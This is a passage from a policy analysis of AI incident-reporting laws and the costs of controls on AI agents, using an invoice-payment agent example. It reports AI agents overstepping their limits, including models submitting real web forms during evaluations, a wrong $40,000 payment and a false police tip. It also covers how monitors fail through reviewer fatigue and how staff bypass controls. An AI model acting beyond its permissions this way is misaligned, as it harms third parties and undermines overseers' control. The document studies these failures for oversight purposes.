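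Delay is expensive when the fault recurs. At a true failure rate of one in 50, the expected loss on those payments is $80,000 a year, or about $220 a day, so a 72-day delay would cost about $15,800. The loss would be far higher for a developer whose customers all had the same fault.

### Duties to report and audit

Several governments now require or expect AI developers to report serious failures. The main rules differ in how soon developers must report and whether an independent party checks them.

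| Rule | Starts | Incident reports | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours for an imminent threat | No audit requirement |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | No audit requirement |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 1, 2027 | Required | Yearly audit from January 1, 2028 |
| EU code of practice | August 2025 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
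| US notification requirement | October 9, 2026 | Immediately | None stated |

The state laws apply to developers of the most advanced models, so the company with the invoice agent would not have to report under them. They also concern very serious harm. In California, reportable incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and a loss of control that causes death or injury, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains. The $40,000 payment to the wrong account and the false police tip would both fall well short of that.

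California's deadline starts at discovery, so it does not shorten the time it takes to discover an incident. If the false tip had counted as a serious incident, Anthropic's nine days would have met California's deadline but missed New York's.

None of the three state laws requires a developer to report which configurations it tested. The California Legislature asks for an incident report to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. New York asks for the same information, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. A developer could mention the tools, permissions and safeguards in the description, but it doesn't have to. California also exempts these reports from its public records law, so another company with the same configuration may never learn of the failure.

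California separately requires developers to issue a transparency report before releasing or modifying a frontier model. According to Brookings, the report includes the model's capabilities, intended uses and restrictions, and risk assessment results. A developer could meet these requirements without saying whether any test used a compacted context. The developer also doesn't have to issue a new report when a customer adds a payments connector.

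Illinois goes furthest of the three states, because New York's legislators dropped outside audits from the final version of their act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The Illinois duty to have a safety framework also begins in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor will check the developer's compliance, and could ask for proof of testing if the framework promised to test certain configurations. A vaguer framework would leave less to check.

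The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a record of configurations. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those with the most capable models send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that describes how they ran and scored their evaluations. Under the code, their tests should also match the model's expected use, including its scaffold and tools. Developers don't have to list which combinations they tested and which they didn't, and the public may see only a summary of the report.

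The US requirement of October 2026 is the broadest and the least precise. White House officials announced it in a statement on the day Anthropic disclosed its October cases. It requires all AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and to repair any harm. Curi and colleagues point out that the statement doesn't make clear what the penalties are or how the government will enforce the requirement. The requirement also doesn't oblige companies to report which configurations they tested.

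It does address a gap in the earlier federal plan. A month before, Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) had reported that the administration's framework gave companies no process for publicly reporting real-world incidents caused by unreleased models. Several of the failures Anthropic disclosed in 2026 involved such models.

Regulators could easily make incident reports more useful by also asking which settings the developer believed were in force and which actually were. In Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises, the two answers would have differed on network access.

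### What the controls cost

Every approval step takes somebody's attention. In the original example, clerks approve 60,000 drafts a year, or about 240 each working day, which takes 1,000 hours a year at a minute each. Approving the 100 riskiest payments would add less than two hours a year, but a clerk who has already clicked "approve" 200 times that day may not read the payment carefully. The company might get more protection by dropping approval for the safest drafts and checking a sample of them instead.

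There is some evidence for this kind of fatigue. Doshi and colleagues warn of it, and Anthropic's reviewers dismissed correct flags when they had many to judge. Experienced Claude Code users also let the agent work without manual approval about twice as often as new users, though some may have good reason to trust it. Anthropic has responded to the dismissed flags by tightening the rules for overruling its monitors and trying to make the flags more accurate. Improving accuracy is probably the more lasting fix, because stricter rules alone don't reduce the number of false alarms.

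Controls can also make a system less useful or reduce what its developer learns about it. In October, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring is reliable. It dropped some public tests and took others offline. This was a reasonable response to models submitting real forms, but Anthropic announced no change to web access in its customers' products, so customers can still use a configuration that the company now tests less.

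People may work around controls that get in their way. If the invoice agent refuses payments on the last day of the month, an employee might upload the invoices to a personal chatbot account, or give another agent the payment password. No register or monitor would cover that work. Restrictions on whole models may have a similar effect. After the US government blocked foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos in June 2026, an open-source AI platform argued, as Semafor reports, that hackers tend to use open models anyway and that the restrictions would mostly weaken defenders. The platform has an interest in that conclusion, but restrictions could plausibly drive people elsewhere.

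Nobody has good figures on how often employees go around the register. The company can look for cases by matching every payment in its bank records to an approved session or a named clerk, since a payment with neither may have come from an unmonitored agent. It can also give employees less reason to go around the register by promising a decision on any new configuration within a day and having a clerk make the payment in the meantime.
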